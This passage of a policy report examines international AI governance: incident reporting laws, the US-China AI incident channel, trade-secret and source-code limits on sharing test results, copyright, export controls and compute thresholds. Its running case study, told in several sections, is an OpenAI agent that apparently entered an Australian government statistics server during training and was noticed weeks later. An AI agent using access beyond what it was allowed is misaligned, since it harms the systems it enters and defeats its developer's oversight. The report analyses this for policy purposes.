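It is least clear whether EU rules required a report. Nobody died, no one has reported an irreversible disruption to the portal, and an intrusion into an Australian computer hardly breaches a European duty to protect fundamental rights. The best argument for a report is that the code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI signed the code, but it could argue that the breach was not serious because the agent appears to have seen no personal records.

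OpenAI might also reply that the duty had not begun, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The Commission's guidelines weaken that argument, since they treat a model's life as starting when its main training run starts. The argument would fail anyway if the agent ran on a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe.

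The case fits none of California's harm categories, so it could be reportable there only as deception. An agent can go where it should not without deceiving its developer, and OpenAI does not say in its account that this one did. Even if it had, the incident would have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would not have been excused on the grounds that the exercise was internal, since California's form has a question specifically about internal use.

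If both laws applied and OpenAI learned of the intrusion on 31 August, the EU code's five-day deadline was 5 September, before OpenAI told Australia. The fifteen-day deadline in its home state, California, was 15 September, five days after it told Australia. If OpenAI learned of the intrusion on 1 August, both deadlines had passed by mid-August.

OpenAI found out what had happened at some point in August, 44 to 74 days into the 84-day delay. Better monitoring might have shortened that part of the delay, but a stricter reporting deadline would not have. The EU code calls for its signatories to have methods for finding serious incidents, Korea requires a monitoring system, and California makes large developers publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents. None of these rules sets a deadline for a developer to notice that its agent has entered a government website. For agents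 with internet access, such a deadline would probably do more than cutting the time allowed for reporting from fifteen days to five.

China's approach of requiring the victim to report would not have helped much either, because it depends on the victim noticing. The Australian government heard about the intrusion from OpenAI, which suggests that its own systems had not raised an alarm, or not one that anybody understood. Australia's data breach scheme has the same weakness, since the duty to report falls on the organisation that holds the personal information rather than on whoever got in.

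### Telling the state that suffered the harm

Every law in the table requires developers to report to their regulator, but, as the last column shows, none creates a duty to notify the injured state. In the EU, reports go to the AI Office and authorities in member states. California lets its officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. Its 24-hour rule requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority with jurisdiction, which could conceivably be a foreign one, but only when someone is about to die or suffer serious injury.

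An Australian official could therefore hope to learn of an incident through a chain of voluntary steps, in which OpenAI reports it to California, California tells the US federal government, and the federal government decides to tell Australia. This might well work because the two countries are close allies, but it would work less well for Kenya, which has weaker ties to the United States.

Other fields have closed this gap by requiring states, rather than companies, to share what they know. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident releases radioactive material that may cross a border, the state where it happened must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. EU cybersecurity law has a similar rule. When a significant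 incident concerns two or more member states, the authority that received the report must inform the others without undue delay.

The equivalent for AI could be a single sentence requiring a government that learns of an incident affecting another party to tell that party within, say, 72 hours. Each state would pass on only what it had received under its own law, so the clause wouldn't require a common definition of a serious incident and would suit states that want to keep different rules. A state like Japan, which receives no mandatory reports, could comply with almost no effort but would have almost nothing to share. Trade secrets may also limit how much detail a government can forward from the reports it receives, although a warning that an agent has entered a particular server needs very little.

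A state could instead require foreign developers to report to it directly when their models cause harm on its territory. Australia has no such law for AI. A state could feasibly enforce one against a company with customers and an office in the country, but if twenty states had such laws, a developer would have to file twenty separate reports during an emergency. When one government has already received a report, it seems better for that government to share it with the others.

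### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is a promise of this second kind, from one government to another. It came out of trade diplomacy. According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, at a round in New York. The leaders' summit in Washington followed.

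The US and Chinese texts agree on nearly everything except the name of the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for President Trump's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese version says "AI incidents". Both governments also said they would resume a dialogue on risks and benefits in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

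Neither text defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who the contacts on each side would be. Bessent narrowed the term a little in November, when he spoke of either government swiftly notifying the other of a serious incident involving its models. This wording is still hard to apply to China, whose developers release many models that anyone can download. If a criminal in a third country uses one to attack an American hospital, it is unclear whether Beijing should regard this as an incident involving its model, or how it would know.

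As of 17 November, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would be reportable or what either side should do after an alert. The choice of a finance minister and a vice premier for the economy as lead officials hints at who might staff it, but isn't reassuring. They can get a president's attention, but they don't run testing bodies. An arrangement inside trade talks may also suffer if those talks go badly.

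Chinese commentators noticed the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed what the November talks should settle. It said the two sides needed to agree on what a major risk is and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They also had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The last item is the most surprising, because a penalty for not reporting would go further than anything in the Paris Declaration. The commentary is not a negotiating position, and it doesn't say what the penalty might be.

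It also reported that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested California could move first while the federal government is slow. This makes some sense because California's statute binds the developers that China worries about. But a state government can't run American foreign policy, and the statute doesn't provide for sharing reports with Beijing.

### What November produced

On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Chinese readout included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Xi called on both countries to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. United Daily News' *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* quotes Trump as telling Fox News that both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety reasons and would work together on reasonable rules.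 On the same trip, he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two remarks are compatible if he has a bilateral deal in mind, but nobody has published one.

The most specific result concerned military AI. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he ranked this among the trip's major achievements. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it. The understanding builds on one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The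 new one is wider, if the Chinese side describes it the same way.

None of this settled the details of the incident channel, which seem to have been left to a separate meeting. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November, although EconoTimes had written on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date. Neither government appears to have published any results from that dialogue. On the public record, the channel has a purpose but no definition, staff or procedure, and nothing either government has published suggests that it is working yet.

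### Why a hotline needs facts from companies

If the agent had opened files on a Chinese health ministry's server on 18 June and the ministry had noticed, Chinese rules would have given it about two hours to report the breach. Chinese officials might then have called Washington the same evening to ask whether the United States was attacking China. The American official on duty would have had no answer, and OpenAI itself would not find out for at least six weeks. No federal statute requires an American developer to report such an event, and the agreements that let American officials test models before release concern testing rather than incident reporting. The official could have called each developer, but a developer that had not searched its logs could have said only that it knew of no problem.

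In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each government owned its weapons and had officers guarding them, so it could find out within hours whether one was missing. It is harder for the US government to learn of an AI incident, because American AI models belong to companies and the agents act on computers that the government doesn't watch.

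A reporting channel also needs people on both sides who will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff might be less likely than ministers to refuse contact in this way, which is a reason to decide early who will staff the channel.

A working channel would therefore depend on domestic rules. Developers would have to keep records of what their agents do, name a contact who can be reached at any hour, and answer urgent government questions within hours. Parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which include the United States and Australia but not China, already do something similar for computer crime. Each keeps a contact point open day and night and can ask the others to have data preserved before anyone deletes it. The US government could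 impose such rules on its own developers without negotiating with anyone, but the current administration prefers not to regulate them.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri called the September agreement a good first step but pointed out that notification works only after something has gone wrong. Better information would not remove this limit. Abiri wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

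The channel's defenders mostly accept these limits and expect less of it. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as The Straits Times reported, that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". He therefore considers a hotline a step in the right direction, but concedes that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond. The title of Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) is an argument for starting before those criteria exist. Officials will find it easier to believe each other in a crisis if they have already discussed smaller matters.

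Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees value in making stability less dependent on two leaders' friendship. He told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability more durable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects cooperation to begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even these.

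One objection to LaRoche's case is that a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so a denial alone proves little. The call would be more useful if the American official could say that a company had found the agent and would shut it down at ten o'clock. The Chinese ministry could then watch its own server to see whether the intrusion stopped, without having to trust Washington's word. Washington would not have to reveal anything about the model, but the company would need to have found its agent in time.

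## Working within intellectual property and secrecy rules

A warning about an intrusion by an AI agent doesn't have to mention the model behind it, but deeper cooperation requires more detail. An institute that relies on a foreign test needs to know how the model behaved, and the officials who know may break the law by telling the institute.

These obstacles come from four bodies of law, and a remedy for one does not address the others, though negotiators often refer to them all as "intellectual property" or "sensitive information".

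| Constraint | What it protects | Step it mainly blocks | What can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Company information that is valuable because it is secret | Passing results, logs and incident details to another government | The company's consent, or a statute that lets officials share with foreign bodies that promise confidentiality |
| Source-code clauses in trade agreements | The software of foreign companies | Mandatory audits that include the code | The clauses' exceptions for regulators, and careful drafting of the audit law |
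| Copyright | The works of authors, artists and publishers | Common rules on training data | Exceptions, licences, or leaving copyright out of the safety agreement |
| Security classification and export controls | National security | Sharing dangerous test material and unreleased models | Security agreements, export licences and cleaned-up summaries |

### Trade secrets

Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, obliges members to protect trade secrets. Information qualifies if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder must be able to stop others from disclosing, acquiring or using it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". An AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, clearly qualify while the developer keeps them on its own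 servers. An unreleased model's test score probably qualifies too, since competitors would pay to know it.

Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement is a weaker obstacle than it looks. It protects companies' secrets against unfair competition, and a government that demands information under a safety law, or sends it in confidence to another regulator, is not competing with the company. Its paragraph on data that companies must submit to governments covers only test data on new medicines and agricultural chemicals. The prohibitions that do stop officials are in domestic law and contracts. In the United States, for example, a federal official who discloses a company's trade secret without legal authority commits a crime.

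The EU's equivalent is Article 78 of the AI Act, which obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167* describes this as a condition for "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Margoni and King (2026) point out that Article 78 is subject to the exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. They also note that the Act gives authorities the sensitive details in confidence, while the public gets a summary of the training content.

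The fifth paragraph of Article 78 of the EU AI Act is the most useful to diplomats. It lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information, where necessary, with other countries' regulatory authorities under confidentiality arrangements that guarantee adequate protection. The EU therefore already has a legal basis for sharing and mainly lacks partners. But the paragraph refers to regulatory authorities, and most AI safety institutes are not regulators, so Britain's and Japan's might not qualify even if they protect secrets well.

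A commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators must meet a test of strict necessity while a company can often obstruct access just by asserting confidentiality. In the Act, that test limits what authorities may request from a company. This affects cooperation because an authority can't share information it never requested. It might struggle to show that a detail is strictly necessary if its only reason for wanting it is that a foreign partner would find it useful.

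Where developers hand over models voluntarily, contracts matter more than statutes. The full terms of most agreements between developers and institutes are not public, but a typical confidentiality agreement limits what the information may be used for and who may see it. An institute that had signed one could learn that a model helps with cyberattacks and have no right to tell the other nine members of the Network. The simplest remedy is to get the developer's consent. When the American institute announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, it planned to give the companies feedback in close collaboration with the British institute, so they presumably accepted one foreign partner from the start.

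Collecting consent one agreement at a time is slow, since five developers and ten institutes would need fifty sets of terms. A coalition could draft one clause on onward sharing for all its members' agreements. The clause might let an institute tell named partners immediately when a test finds a serious danger, and send them the scores after release unless the developer objects within, say, ten days. Developers would want to know who the partners are. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) notes that a network can save companies some work by centralising the exchange of information, but also creates more places from which proprietary information can leak.

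### Sorting what institutes could exchange

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way to decide what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the Network. The institutes would ask whether the information could be proprietary or commercially sensitive, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If the answer to both questions is no, the item is a "No Brainer" and the institutes should share it by default. If either answer is yes, the item is "High Trust" and they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. Unclear cases fall into a "Gray Area", which the institutes should decide one by one.

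Her easy category contains standards for evaluation and risk management, software for running tests, definitions of AI incidents, and lessons on building an institute. The contested middle category includes preliminary research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, and test results from models already on the market. The most sensitive category includes unreleased models and detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers.

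The table applies Thurnherr's sorting to five items that negotiators are likely to discuss. She does not rate jailbreaks or system logs by name, so those two ratings are based on her questions and the closest items she does rate.

| Item | Rating | Reason | What would make it easier to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | Easy for general standards and software, contested for full instructions | Detailed instructions can show a criminal how to draw out a dangerous ability | Leaving out the dangerous tasks |
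| Score | High trust before release, contested afterwards | It tells competitors how good the model is | The developer's consent |
| Jailbreak | High trust while it works, contested after a fix | Anyone who obtains it can misuse the model, and it may also work on other models | Waiting until developers have repaired the weakness |
| System log | High trust if complete | It can contain personal data, the developer's instructions and details of weak systems | Sending only the entries that concern the recipient |
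| Model weights | High trust | Whoever has them has the model | Very little, unless the developer publishes them |

A bad score is most useful to another government before the model is released, but Thurnherr thinks the Network should not receive scores then. A warning without the score would solve part of this problem. The institute could tell its partners that an unreleased model is unusually good at attacking industrial control systems, without naming the model or revealing how it compares with its rivals. The partners could then start repairing their own systems.

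Sharing part of a log while keeping the rest secret is easier than it appears. After the intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal, Australia needed only the entries that recorded what the agent did on the Australian server. OpenAI would have had better reasons to protect the records of the rest of the training exercise.

Thurnherr worries most about losing developers' trust, since an institute that cannot compel them to share information may get none if it shares too widely. She acknowledges that this concern would weaken if institutes gained the power to compel disclosure. Her framework also takes the point of view of the two countries with the best access. Kenya might well consider a result that affects its own banks too important to leave to British or American discretion. Even so, the categories are a good basis for a first agreement, because a coalition can exchange the easy items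 before resolving the hard ones. Common incident reporting and recognition of foreign assessments will eventually require sharing some items from the other two categories.

### How the EU and the United States came to trust each other's factory inspections

European and American medicines regulators faced a similar problem and took two decades to solve it. Both inspect factories for good manufacturing practice, the rules that keep medicines consistent and uncontaminated, and their reports describe proprietary equipment and processes. Because each side did its own checks, both sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even when it had an excellent record.

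In 1998 the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement with an annex on these inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years from 1 December 1998 to decide whether the systems of the EU's 15 member states were equivalent to its own. *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found the FDA poorly prepared more than eight months into that period. The annex contained about 30 criteria, but the FDA had not decided how to apply them, or which features of its own system a European system had to share. It expected to need about $10 million and 125 staff-years. The two sides also disagreed on what "good manufacturing practice" meant and settled for each using its own definition.

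FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) confirms that the annex was never fully implemented. Implementing it became a larger task in 2004, when ten more countries, most of them formerly communist, joined the EU. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017) reports that the FDA's main concern was whether every national inspectorate was competent, and that the enlargement made this question critical.

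*EU-US MRA*, a notice for drug manufacturers, dates the first confidentiality arrangements between the FDA and European regulators to 2003, but these did not cover trade secrets. For years, European regulators sent the FDA complete inspection reports, while the FDA blacked out the trade secrets in the reports it sent back. According to Schwartz (2017), in *Another Brick in the Wall*, the Europeans could make little use of the redacted reports when deciding whether to act against an American factory. Reform probably seemed less urgent in Washington because the FDA was already receiving full reports.

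Congress changed the law in 2012. The FDA could now share trade secrets from inspections without the manufacturer's consent, on four conditions.

- The head of the FDA must certify that the foreign government has the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets, and may not delegate this decision.
- The foreign government must promise in writing to keep the information from the public, unless the manufacturer permits disclosure or the US health secretary declares a relevant emergency.
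- The foreign government must have the power to obtain the same information itself.
- It may use the information only for civil regulation.

Congress gave the FDA narrower authority to share trade secrets that do not come from inspections. If a drug has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm, the FDA may share them to alert a foreign government that it may need to investigate.

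The law alone did not produce an agreement. In 2014 the FDA began to observe the audits in which European inspectorates check one another. The first it observed was an audit of Sweden's inspectorate by British and Norwegian officials (RAPS, 2017). The FDA then assessed each country itself, reading that country's legislation, conflict-of-interest rules, training records and sample reports. Trade secrets were still "a major sticking point" for both sides in October 2016, according to *US, EU Look to Mutually Recognize GMP Inspections by January 2017* (Brennan, 2016).

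A new annex followed in March 2017. Under the EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), a foreign inspectorate can qualify without having identical procedures. A side that accepts its report relies on the facts in it but still decides for itself what to do about them. A regulator has 30 days to send a report the other side requests. Either side can suspend an inspectorate, inspect a factory itself, or reject a report, though it must give reasons for a rejection.

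That August, the Commission's health department and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) signed the confidentiality commitment. In the text published by the FDA, they promise to rely in good faith on any suitable exception in EU law when someone requests public access to the FDA's information. They also promise to tell the FDA promptly if a court or parliament tries to obtain the information, unless doing so would harm the proceedings. The parties did not intend the text to create rights or obligations under international law. The FDA also needed an agreement with each EU country before it could send that country unredacted reports (Brennan, 2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*).

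Recognition began on 1 November 2017 with eight national inspectorates. Slovakia's was the last to qualify, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline. The EU had said the deal would end if that deadline was missed. The deal has since expanded, though it still doesn't cover human vaccines. According to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), EU authorities have been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States since October 2025, and the FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary inspectorates in May 2026.

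### How much of the delay was due to secrecy

Secrecy probably caused less than half of the nearly 19 years between the first annex and the start of recognition. In 1999 the FDA had no method for judging inspectorates, and protecting confidential documents was only one of several subjects on the agenda. Even if Congress had passed the 2012 law in 1998, the FDA would still not have known how to judge 15 inspectorates, let alone 28.

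The years after 2012 support the same conclusion. The FDA held its new power for five years before certifying the Europeans, and spent much of that time observing audits. The 2017 annex tied the start of recognition to the number of completed competence assessments. Even after the EU bodies signed the confidentiality commitment, these assessments took almost two more years. Abdoo (2019), an FDA official, recalled that the benefits "seemed obvious" at the outset, so nobody had to be persuaded that the idea was worthwhile.

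But recognition could not have worked properly without the change in the law. The EMA called the ability to share information the foundation of the agreement, and a European regulator can hardly rely on redacted findings. The two causes also overlap, because certifying that a foreign agency can keep a secret means judging its competence.

An American law on AI could copy the 2012 conditions and let CAISI, the American institute, share with its foreign counterparts what developers show it. The EU's AI Office would meet the third condition because it can demand access to models, but Britain's institute would not, because it depends on developers' agreement. For CAISI to share with Britain's institute, Congress would have to drop that condition or Britain would have to give its institute the power to demand information.

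The route for dangerous drugs may be easier to copy. A similar route for AI would let American officials warn another government about a model with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm, without first settling everything else. Coalitions should start their assessments early and assess institutions, because institutions last longer than models. The FDA needed five years to examine the EU's inspectorates for human medicines, and developers would replace a frontier model several times in five years.

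### Source-code clauses and mandatory audits

Several trade agreements restrict governments' access to foreign companies' source code, the instructions that programmers write. Technology companies wanted this protection mainly because some governments, notably China's, had made market access depend on handing over technology. The same clauses might prevent a state from auditing an AI model before its release.

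Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, forbids a party to require "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" owned by a person of another party. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code", and it applies when access is a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. A regulator may still demand the code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

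Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Britain has also joined, has a similar ban but different exceptions. The ban covers only "mass-market software" and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A party may require changes to source code so that the software complies with its laws. Unlike the USMCA, the article has no general exception for inspections. Because the United States is not a member, the clause protects Canada's Cohere from Japanese demands but not software owned by the American company OpenAI.

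In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for source-code rules in World Trade Organization talks, to leave room for domestic regulation. The Trump administration returned to them in its own deals. The reciprocal trade agreement it signed with Malaysia in October 2025 bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. "Proprietary knowledge" is broader than source code and could well include model weights. The United States negotiated more such agreements in 2026, and a government that has signed one should check whether it contains an exception for regulators before drafting an audit law.

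Suppose a Canadian law barred companies from selling a frontier model until Canadian testers had examined it. If the testers only send the model prompts and read its answers, they see no source code, so the USMCA's source code clause does not apply. The clause probably allows access to the weights too, since it would be hard to argue that they are an algorithm expressed in source code. The dispute would be about audits that include the code for training the model or for its safety filters.

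On a strict reading, the clause forbids that audit. The law would make access to the code a condition of sale for every developer, which the first paragraph prohibits. The exception doesn't apply because it covers a "specific" examination, and the law would cover all models. If every routine check counted as specific, governments could avoid the ban by calling their demands inspections.

On a permissive reading, each examination is specific because a named authority examines a named model. The exception does not require the authority to suspect anything. It lists inspections and examinations alongside investigations, and listing them would add little if the exception covered only suspected violations. The USMCA also has general exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect human life or health, and a broad exception for essential security interests.

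No trade panel appears to have decided between the permissive and strict readings. The permissive reading seems better when an examiner asks for particular files to answer a particular question, and the strict one when the law obliges every developer to deposit all its code in advance. Canada could avoid most of the risk by requiring a behavioural test of every model and letting its testers order access to code only when the test leaves a question open, and only with written reasons. The EU's AI Act takes a somewhat similar approach to high-risk systems, letting authorities see source code only if it is necessary and other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

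Trade agreement clauses on source code can influence a law without any lawsuit. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* reports on internal European Commission documents that Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained through a freedom of information request. The documents show that the Commission's trade department asked for changes to the draft AI Act. Access to source code for authorities and outside auditors became narrower because of a digital trade agreement. Officials who draft AI laws should therefore expect objections from their own trade ministry well before any foreign government complains.

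### Copyright

Copyright comes up in AI negotiations mostly because developers copy enormous numbers of books, articles and pictures to train their models. Countries disagree about whether this copying requires permission.

| Jurisdiction | May a company train on protected works without permission? |
|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if it has lawful access and the rightholder has not opted out |
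| Japan | Usually, if the purpose is not to enjoy the work itself and the copying does not unreasonably harm the owner |
| Singapore | Yes, for computational analysis of works it can lawfully access, and a contract cannot remove this right |
| United States | It depends on whether a court considers the copying fair use |
| United Kingdom | The statutory exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research |

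American judges have reached different results on fair use. In February 2025 a court rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had copied a publisher's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. In June a judge in California found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta but suggested that authors could win such cases with better evidence that AI-generated books harm the market for theirs.

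Britain's position is the least settled. In late 2024 the government preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out, as in the EU. It dropped the idea after protests from musicians and writers, and had not chosen a replacement when it reported to Parliament in March 2026. In November 2025 the High Court ruled, in a case brought by Getty Images, that an image model was not an "infringing copy" of the pictures used to train it, because it did not store them.

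The EU tries to apply its copyright opt-out rule beyond its borders. A developer that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU must have a policy for respecting opt-outs made under EU law, and the AI Act's preamble extends this duty to models trained elsewhere. A company could therefore train a model lawfully in Singapore and still fail to meet its EU obligations when it sells that model in France.

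Companies disagreed over the EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the whole code. Google did too, but warned that departures from EU copyright law, or requirements that exposed trade secrets, could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Meta did not sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the AI Act.

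xAI's choice is the best evidence that copyright need not stop cooperation on safety. The company rejected the EU's approach to copyright and still accepted its approach to testing and incident reports, because the drafters had kept the two apart. A coalition whose members include both Japan and France should do the same. If it made access to joint testing depend on common training-data rules, it would import a dispute between authors and technology companies that has little to do with whether a model helps someone build a weapon.

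Copyright does affect testing in a few ways. An institute that builds a test from textbook questions may need a licence before it sends them abroad. To check whether a model saw the test questions during training, evaluators may have to search copies of protected works, which their country's law may not allow. These problems are small compared with those trade secrets cause, and institutes can mostly avoid them by writing their own questions. Copyright is a much more serious obstacle to a shared AI law, since any such law would have to favour either authors or developers.

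### Classified information and export controls

A company can waive its trade secrets but not a government's security rules, which matter most for tests of the gravest dangers. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires knowing which answers are correct, and in the United States much of that knowledge is secret by law from the moment anyone produces it. The test questions, the grading and the score may all be classified.

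Governments have ways of sharing even highly sensitive secrets. The United States and Britain have exchanged information on nuclear weapons under a special agreement since 1958. For less sensitive secrets, many pairs of states have general agreements on how each will store and handle the other's classified documents. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) suggests that AI safety institutes build on these channels, and notes that governments already have systems for deciding which information can go to which countries. A state that receives a secret usually needs the supplier's consent to pass it on. This works between two allies but is clumsy in a network of ten members, where Kenya or Singapore may have no agreement on classified information with the state that holds the result.

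Sharing a version with the secrets removed is often enough. Intelligence services write some reports with a line across the page, so that they can give foreign partners the text below it and keep the sources above it secret. Similarly, when the US nuclear security agency helped Anthropic detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology, it gave the company a list of warning signs written at a level of secrecy that the company's staff could see. An institute could also tell its partners that a model had crossed a threshold agreed in advance, without sending them the test questions. However, the partners would have to trust its grading, so they would have less reason to act on the result than if they could repeat the test.

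Export controls are easier to overlook because they can apply to information that is not secret. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An American evaluator may therefore need a licence to show a Japanese colleague a controlled technical file at a meeting in San Diego. Published information is generally exempt, which is another reason joint tests are much easier to organise on models that anyone can download than on unreleased ones.

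In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped them in May, before companies had to comply. This or a later administration could restore them, so a long-term testing agreement should provide for such controls. American rules contain exceptions for some exports to the agencies of friendly governments. In 2024 the United States exempted Britain and Australia from many licence requirements for military technology, after requiring both to have comparable export laws.

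China's data security law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, and the country's export rules cover some algorithms. If a Chinese company's AI agent hacked an American hospital, the company might not be allowed to answer the FBI's questions, even if it wanted to. China and the United States could agree that each will approve in advance a short list of facts that companies may release during an incident, such as when the agent was active, which servers it reached and whether it is still running.

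## Working with different national standards

A state that receives a complete foreign test report may still be unable to use it, because its own law may cover different models or require different evidence. Before looking for a remedy, a negotiator should compare which models each law covers, what developers have to do, who checks compliance, and what the penalty is.

The law firm White & Case points out that AI rules have no consistent legal form. Some are statutes, and others are executive orders or extensions of existing rules.

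### Which models each law covers

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | South Korea, AI Basic Act | China, generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations that also meet two other conditions | Services offered to the public in China, whatever the training compute |
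| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life, and submit the results | Assess the service's security and register it, if it could influence public opinion |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | The state's Attorney General, who enforces the law but does not test models | The science ministry | The Cyberspace Administration |
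| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers | 30 million won, about $20,000 | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

The operations in the table are the additions and multiplications a computer performs while training a model. For most language models, a good estimate of their number is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, which three institutes tested together in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

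A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's rules for the most capable models but not under California's or South Korea's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ passes all three thresholds, but they have different legal effects. Crossing California's threshold is enough to bring a model under the law, while crossing the EU's only creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power as posing systemic risk.

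South Korea's compute threshold is the first of three conditions. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists the other two as the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had already estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold, so either the government doubted such estimates or the other two conditions exclude some models that exceed it. A negotiator who compared only the thresholds would conclude that Korea and California regulate the same models, although the Korean government believed in January that its criteria covered none.

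California also considers revenue, reserving its heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Model and developer | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ operations, revenue of $2 billion | Full duties | None | None |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations, revenue of $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Duties only if the model meets the other two conditions |
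| 5 × 10²⁶ operations, revenue of $100 million | Full duties | A basic report on the model, and incident reports | Duties only if the model meets the other two conditions |

A young company could fit the last row by raising billions from investors before it sells much, although training such a model costs far more than most companies with $100 million in revenue can afford. California would not require it to publish a safety framework, even though its model could be just as dangerous as the one in the row above.

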